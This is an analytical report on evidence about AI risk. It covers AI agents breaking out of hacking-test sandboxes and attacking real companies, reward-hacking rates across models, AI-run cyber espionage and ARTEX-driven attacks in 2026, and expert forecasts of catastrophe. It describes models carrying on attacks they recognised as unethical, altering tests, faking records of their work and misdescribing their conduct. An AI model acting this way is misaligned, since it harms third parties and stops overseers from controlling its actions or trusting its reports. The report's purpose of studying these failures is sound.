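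Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. In May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over the software service, but they made some repairs and restarted the hacking tests two days later.

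OpenAI has since shut down the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, restricted its agents' internet access and extended automated monitoring to training and testing. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

These reports largely settle the factual dispute between LeCun and Amodei. LeCun is right that the sandbox leaked, but the agents did not do exactly what their operators had asked. METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

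### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that six of these tests had led to break-ins at three organisations. In all six, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which was running the exercises.

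In four runs the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company. It took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Claude Mythos 5 made the most extensive effort. It planned to upload a malicious package to a public software library, expecting the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried several ways to raise money for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used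 login details from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It then promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing companies.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a hacking test. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta promised a report after its investigation. In a letter to Zuckerberg two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and also questioned Meta's own precautions, including how it decides to relax a model's safeguards for a test.

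Google was the last of the four companies to have its incidents made public. In May, Gemini broke into three companies during another of Irregular's exercises, again after a fictional company had been given a real company's name. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found working login details in a public repository in the other two. Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google confirmed them on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them, and said that it had contacted the victims and that Irregular had changed its testing.

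The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved mistakes by the same testing company, so they aren't independent evidence of how often AI escapes from tests. They do show that models from three developers would attack a real organisation when a test accidentally let them reach one.

### How often models cheat in tests

Researchers can also give many models the same opportunity to misbehave and count how many do. They usually look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model told to repair a program might alter the tests that check the repair.

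The security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of AI systems acting outside their instructions, on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 25 scenarios. Reward-hacking rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
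| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan (2026) pays for these public tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models, so its good behaviour in the tests suggests that very capable models don't necessarily cheat often. However, some of that behaviour could come from recognising that it is in a test.

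AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated in hacking tests. AISI thinks the way developers train a model strongly affects this rate. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

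Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model could cheat less often but do more damage when it does. A low rate of cheating is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. At a rate of 0.8%, a company running 1,000 agents on tasks like Gray Swan's would expect about eight to cheat. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours.

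METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that disavowed cheating when asked about it but cheated when given a task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain all of this behaviour. Models' accounts of their own conduct are also unreliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Misaligned goals or faulty tests

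Some people see these cases as the first signs of AI systems pursuing goals against their makers' wishes. Others think the models took their tasks too literally in badly built tests, and that engineers routinely fix faults like these.

Good evidence supports the engineering explanation. The tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. This finding is of limited reassurance, because the argument that AI systems would seek power doesn't require them to invent a goal, and the goal of passing a test could be enough.

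Faulty set-ups don't explain every case, either. In August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a hacking test. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

If the models were simply confused about what was real, they should have stopped once they found out. Some did.

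| Model | Response to signs that it was attacking something real |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real in all four runs and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic's research model | Decided that the target was real and stopped |
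| Gemini | Stopped, according to Google |

Anthropic's research model was the newest of its three, which might mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident. The exercises differed and included only a few runs.

Some of the agents' conduct at OpenAI is also hard to explain as an excessive desire to finish a task. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in teams, which may explain this, but METR's investigation didn't cover training.

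OpenAI's own investigation makes the two explanations hard to separate. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, using a website that had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that it could take full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced its research model. The result was a model more inclined to break rules when it got stuck, which is what alignment researchers worry about, though this could also be called an ordinary engineering fault. OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in a rare combination of circumstances.

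The remaining disagreement is whether better tests and training will be enough as models become more capable. Researchers could test this by giving models solvable tasks with explicit limits and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. If misconduct almost disappeared, the engineering explanation would look much stronger. It would look weaker if models broke the rules when they had no score to gain, or if models trained not to cheat in one way began cheating in another in unfamiliar situations.

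Deceiving people would be more worrying than deceiving a scoring program. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked records of what an agent had done, but the fakes it saw were small and obvious trials meant for the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description.

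None of these incidents was a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense, because OpenAI could shut its model down once it knew what was happening. Their report found that the systems of 2025 could not yet escape control in that sense but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working without supervision. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* similarly judges that agents' observed abilities fall well short of what they would need to survive a determined effort to shut them down. Still, OpenAI's agents had internet access for 12 days before the company connected them with the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already cut them off.

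### What the known cases leave out

Companies largely decide which incidents the public hears about. Google's case became public almost two months after Irregular told the company about it. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University asking OpenAI for "far more details". OpenAI later published a long report and let METR examine about 1,300 transcripts, which is unusually open. But OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note.

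METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents' conduct too charitably.

It is also hard to estimate how often incidents happen unless someone counts the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic's review, a rare partial count, found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At OpenAI, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched on ExploitGym used the message board, or between 1% and 6%. Of the agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Because the rate of misconduct depends so heavily on the situation, a single rate would be of little use for predicting the next incident.

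Test results are hard to apply to ordinary use, partly because most people never ask a model to hack anything. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found that small changes to the prompt had a large effect on cheating when it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four invented scenarios. OpenAI reports that its models became more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during the ExploitGym test when it added the instructions and software that customers' versions have.

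But agents can also start hacking during tasks that don't call for it. The earliest attempt in OpenAI's account came on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet and couldn't open the Google Drive links in it. It tried to break into the internal software service to get online. Office workers often come across broken links, and they will increasingly ask agents to deal with them.

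## AI in real cyberattacks

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, but spies and criminals use AI to break into computers on purpose. In about a year, some of them have gone from asking AI for help with an attack to having it carry out most of it. The attacks of autumn 2026 disrupted several governments, but the harm was far below the usual thresholds for a catastrophe. It is often hard to tell how much AI contributed because victims publish few technical details.

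### From assistant to operator

Until 2025, attackers mostly used AI as an assistant. Woodward and Rogoyski say attackers used it to write malware faster, translate text, research targets and write better phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. Google also describes HONESTCUE, an experimental malware family that uses Gemini to generate code for the next stage of an attack.

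In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first suspicious activity to mid-September. The group had built its own software around Anthropic's coding agent and tricked the agent into treating the work as defensive security testing.

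The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. People stepped in only at a few decision points. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and succeeded against a few.

The evidence that AI was involved is unusually good in this case, because Anthropic runs the model and could examine what it did. Outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure, though, and the AI's share of the work is a poor measure of how much the attackers still depended on their own skill. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most of the tools were unsophisticated and freely available. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check them.

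### The attacks of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, attackers no longer had to build such software themselves. ARTEX, a Chinese tool that appeared in July, is meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It connects a language model to several agents that carry out the steps of an attack. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that ARTEX's developer disowned the criminal uses and stopped publishing the code, but many copies were already circulating. The security company Censys found about 1,500 copies running on the internet. Roughly a tenth were on machines that also ran at least one tool common in cyberattacks, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

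On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a tool that it says lets people with very little technical skill attack many targets at once. The notice, quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* (2026), describes intrusions that went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

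The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October and disclosed it on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that an investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool. Regnier didn't name the tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU, which oversees the digital security of EU institutions, had detected ARTEX. If that is right, the attribution to AI has a specific technical basis, although the Commission hasn't published it.

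The attack disrupted systems for payslips, timesheets and medical reimbursements, reportedly for ten days, but staff still got paid. Regnier said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a breach affecting some of them.

Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its online system for export permits on 25 November and had the system running again three days later. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said the activity "appears to be" the result of threats using AI-enabled tools. The government didn't say why it suspected AI, who the attackers were or whether they had taken anything, and it didn't link the breach to the attacks in Europe.

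Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took its online services for pensions and benefits offline in the last week of November after a cyberattack. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham attributed the attack to AI because of the "speed and nature of the activity". The department kept paying benefits as normal and put 600 extra staff on its helplines. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the government has not identified the AI tools and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

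Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because attackers have long used ordinary programs to repeat simple steps quickly. For example, the thieves who stole from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October moved most of the assets across ten blockchains (the shared ledgers that record who owns a cryptocurrency) in about 20 minutes. They could do this because they had spent at least 36 hours preparing, according to Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation*. They had tested their code and signed 50 authorisations in advance.

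Investigators estimate that the Binance thieves took 6.3 billion dollars, more than in any previous cryptocurrency theft. News reports often mention the theft alongside AI attacks, but investigators attribute it to North Korean hackers and cite no evidence of AI. The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) reports that Binance's first findings were an engineer's compromised laptop and unauthorised access to part of its internal systems. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs recognised methods from earlier North Korean thefts and blames the group that stole about 1.5 billion dollars from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, before the first reported attack run mostly by AI. The Binance thieves may have used AI at some stage, perhaps to compromise the laptop, but counting the 6.3 billion dollars as damage done by AI would require evidence of that.

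In November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but gave no number. It added that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that AI tools gave attackers no capability they would typically lack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But AI has made attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent, which can matter a great deal to an organisation whose old weaknesses nobody had previously bothered to exploit.

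### Reuters' survey of 16 firms

Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to cyberattacks, provide technology or sell insurance. Most reported large increases in breaches in October 2026, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) gives these figures for individual companies.

| Company | Reported change | Compared with |
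|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold rise in regular customers' calls for response teams | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches tripled | Not stated |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or similar periods |
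| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, with severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

SentinelOne said it had handled more incidents in October than in any earlier month. Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft also reported increases but gave no figures. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year.

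These companies sell protection against attacks, so they benefit when customers are afraid. But Sophos, Huntress and Rapid7 benefit too, which makes their less alarming figures more credible. Christiaan Beek, a vice-president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. At Sophos, the number of incidents stayed flat but billable hours rose 23%, so a typical case may have required more work.

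The results also depend on who each company's clients are. Huntress mainly protects small and medium-sized businesses and could miss a wave of attacks on large ones. Companies that specialise in emergencies hear from organisations already in trouble. When these companies are fully booked, a victim may call several, and each may count the call.

A security company that gains clients can report more breaches even when its clients are no less safe. If it handles 100 breaches among 1,000 clients one year and 150 among 1,500 the next, its total rises by 50%, but there is still one breach for every ten clients. Better detection can also raise the total. News of serious flaws in October probably led many organisations to search their systems, and some may have found intrusions that began months earlier.

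The survey is fairly good evidence that demand for emergency help rose sharply, because so many competing companies reported it. It is weaker evidence that successful attacks rose as much. It is weakest as evidence of AI's contribution, because the companies counted all incidents, not only those involving AI. The timing is consistent with AI contributing, since attackers started using ARTEX by August.

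### Official counts

Governments have less commercial interest in the threat, but their figures don't show a steady rise either. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A year earlier it received 1,727 reports, of which 429 needed support and 204 were nationally significant. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives a figure of 89 nationally significant attacks for the year before that. Nationally significant attacks more than doubled and then fell by 61%, for reasons that are unclear. The latest figures stop just before the rise that the NCSC reported from September.

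A British government survey asks a sample of businesses whether they have suffered a breach or attack, so it can estimate the share affected rather than only count cases. In 2025–26, 43% said they had, about the same as the year before, while ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. Most of the incidents were phishing, which many businesses experience without losing anything. The next edition should give a better idea of what happened in the autumn than any security company's case count.

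Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) reported a much steeper rise. Its director, Arne Christian Haugstøyl, said on 27 October that successful operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled in six months, according to European Pravda's *Норвегія заявила про високий рівень кіберризиків для національної безпеки* (2026). UA.News' *Norway raises cyber risk level to high* gives the period as a year.

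But NSM said it had not yet recorded any offensive use of AI in Norway. It may have missed some, since an intrusion doesn't always show what software the attacker used. If it missed none, successful attacks tripled for reasons other than AI. Politics may be one, because a pro-Russian group had attacked Norwegian government services in August over the country's support for Ukraine.

Reported losses vary too much from quarter to quarter to reveal a trend quickly, and a few large frauds can change the total more than hundreds of small ones. NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* records direct losses of 3.2 million New Zealand dollars, down from 12.4 million in the previous quarter. NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) reports that losses then rose 76% to 5.6 million in early 2026, while incidents rose only from 1,131 to 1,164.

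Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they could calculate losses per customer. Reuters included insurers in its survey, but its report gives no figures for claims. Insurance also covers only part of the damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest American companies and expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of that.

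### How far the harm is from a catastrophe

Even the largest recent losses are well below 100 billion dollars.

| Event | Estimated loss | Share of 100 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 10% |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.3 billion | 6.3% |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | $5.4 billion | 5.4% |

NotPetya is the usual benchmark for the cost of a single cyberattack. Russian military hackers released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread between computers using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their files by paying. The damage soon reached far beyond Ukraine and stopped work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House roughly estimated the cost at 10 billion dollars, and the true figure would have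 to be ten times higher for NotPetya to meet the threshold.

About 16 thefts the size of the one at Binance would total 100 billion dollars. Stolen money also differs from destroyed property because someone still has it. Binance promised to cover its users' losses, and its partners froze about 3 billion dollars of the affected assets. The theft may also do harm that the 6.3 billion dollar figure doesn't measure, for instance by paying for North Korean weapons.

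The million-death threshold is much further away. In 2020 a woman died after a ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital led paramedics to take her to another city, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her. The link between attack and death was clearer after a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

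Studying individual cases misses deaths that nobody connects with an attack, so researchers also compare death rates. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, estimated that from 2016 to 2021, ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The true toll is probably higher, since the study left out other patients and other countries. But even a hundred times the estimate would be 4,200 to 6,700 deaths, less than 1% of a million.

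This record is somewhat reassuring, and it supports the critics who say that people usually recover from cyberattacks. But a record of smaller attacks can't rule out a much larger one or show how much damage it would do.

### Why losses could spread together

Large losses become more likely when many organisations depend on the same thing. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a breach each year. If the breaches are independent, about ten companies suffer one in an average year, and there is almost never a year with more than 30. If the only danger is instead a 1% chance each year of a flaw in a program they all use, the long-run average is still ten breaches a year, but all 1,000 happen together in one year out of 100. Several years without a breach are therefore weak evidence of how large the risk is.

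Maersk had about 150 copies of the records that control access to its network, so that if one machine failed, the others could replace it. This didn't protect the company from an attack that could reach all of them. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

Some attacks in 2026 also spread through shared suppliers. The FBI linked ARTEX to a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, a company that provides online backups. The attackers then tried to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations that depended on those customers. The Paypers (2026) reports that in October, hackers disabled refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets by attacking software that supermarkets across Europe use. The attack also affected meat suppliers in Britain.

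AI could make such losses larger by helping attackers find flaws in widely used software. It could also weaken the protection organisations get from using different systems, if agents can adapt an attack to each system. The autumn attacks are some evidence that one tool can attack many targets quickly, but not that it can bring down thousands of organisations at once.

Attackers also have limited capacity. Reuters reports that one American company agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. AI may have sped up break-ins but not negotiations. The need to negotiate slows criminals who want to be paid, but not a government that wants to destroy as much as possible.

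### What defenders have done with AI

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that repair software without human help. The systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 61%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Britain's Project DROMOS has since used leading AI models to search government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The government still has to confirm and repair them.

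A more lasting approach is to write software that a computer can verify is free of certain kinds of flaw. Engineers did this for seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system), but the proof took about 20 person-years of expert work. AI can now write many such proofs with much less human labour. However, a proof covers only the properties people have specified, and it can't stop an employee from giving a password to a thief.

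Most attacks still rely on such ordinary weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems among those that agents exploit. Well-known remedies include removing services from the public internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting fake passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder tries them. These measures should work against AI agents as well as human attackers, but organisations have been slow to adopt them. Only a quarter of the businesses in the British government's survey had a formal incident response plan.

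Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks automated defence may struggle to keep up with automated attack, mainly for organisational reasons. An attacker who breaks a hospital's computers by mistake loses little, while a defender who does the same could harm patients. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports his advice to start with the lowest-risk actions, often ones in which AI only advises a person. That is sensible, but it means people will still limit the speed of defence even if the AI gets much faster. CERT-EU, which has built its own AI system for penetration testing, is more optimistic. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* says defenders can gain "real ground" if they adopt AI systematically.

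Finding software flaws can itself cause disruption. Researchers used AI to find flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline because of these flaws.

Defenders also caused much of the visible disruption in the autumn attacks, because the Commission, Canada and the DWP took services offline as a precaution. So an attacker who gets only a little way into a network can still deprive people of a service for days. But the shutdowns may well have prevented worse damage, and Canada's lasted only three days.

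Hurried repairs can do similar harm. The Paypers reports that experts blamed them for outages at banks and in Microsoft's applications, and for grounding aircraft across the United States for several hours. Testing every repair thoroughly would prevent some of these failures, but it would give attackers more time to exploit the flaws. From outside, it can be hard to tell a failed repair from an attack. A ransomware gang claimed responsibility for outages at Visa and JPMorgan in November, but both companies said they had found no evidence of a cyberattack.

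## Expert surveys and forecasts

Past attacks can't show how likely a much larger disaster is, so researchers also ask people to estimate the chance. The lowest and highest median estimates both came from superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests. They gave a 0.0001% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2030, and a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk comes from such differences in the question, but some remains when everyone answers the same one.

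### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons in between. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, from biased decisions to weapons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

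For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a total surveillance state. Experts did this for two scenarios: business as usual, in which governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks, and pragmatic mitigations, in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks.

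| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment, and none fell below 5%.

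These figures can't simply be added together, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are correlated. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is 10% if the catastrophes always occur together and 85% if they are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

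Some of the risks also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI can do, whether through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. A virus that terrorists designed with AI could count as both. The probability of at least one of the two catastrophes could therefore be anywhere from 21.5%, if one always came with the other, to 42.5%, if they never occurred together. A different group of experts also rated each risk, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so no single group rated all 24.

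### How far to trust the Delphi figures

People who worry about AI are more likely to spend time on a survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through direct invitations, referrals from participants, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Only 163 (20%) of the 826 people whose invitations they could track completed the survey. Commercial interest is a less likely source of exaggeration, since only nine of the experts who named their type of employer worked at a leading AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

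The threshold also treats very different harms as equal, so an expert who gave a risk 20% could have been imagining a pandemic or a very expensive computer failure. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars. By that measure, a million deaths would be at least 100 times as bad as losing 100 billion dollars. That loss is labelled "economic collapse" on the scale, but it is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

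Some experts may also have counted losses that build up slowly. One wrote that even with pragmatic mitigations, it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below 20 billion dollars a year. Five years at that rate would reach the catastrophic threshold without any single disaster.

Another expert asked what the harm from AI should be compared with. Doctors estimate kidney function with a statistical formula that has overestimated it for some groups of patients and kept them from getting transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance won't cover, it is unclear how many of the resulting deaths to blame on the formula. Similarly, a harmful AI system may replace something worse.

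The mitigation scenario is just as open to interpretation. Saeri and colleagues kept its description short to avoid tying experts to particular policies, so one expert might have pictured a few company guidelines and another a strict licensing system. The fall from about 21% to 12% shows that the panel expected precautions to help, but not which precautions or how much any of them would achieve.

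Finally, the Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8%, although nearly all of them think the risk is small. Most of the other surveys report medians, which a few extreme answers hardly affect.

For these reasons, the study is better evidence of which risks worry specialists than of how likely a catastrophe is. Even on which risks were most worrying, agreement was limited. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

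### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other threats made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and could revise them.

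Forecasting contests usually reward accurate predictions, but nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. For distant events, the institute therefore rewarded participants for accurately predicting the other participants' answers. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the institute to summarise the AI results, gives these medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
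|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

All participants answered the same questions, so the gap between the groups reflects real disagreement. Different expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of it. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

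Much of the debate was about whether AI could kill everyone even if it had that goal. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that AI would have little reason to spend the many resources needed to find them. Others replied that AI might invent new weapons and would need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view when nobody will check their forecast for decades.

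The format may also have hindered agreement. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of the reasoning. Commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to agree is therefore only weak evidence that better conversations would fail too.

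About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters may have had shared assumptions of their own. Participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar cautions that this may be weak evidence for the lower figures, because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another and may have known what their friends would say.

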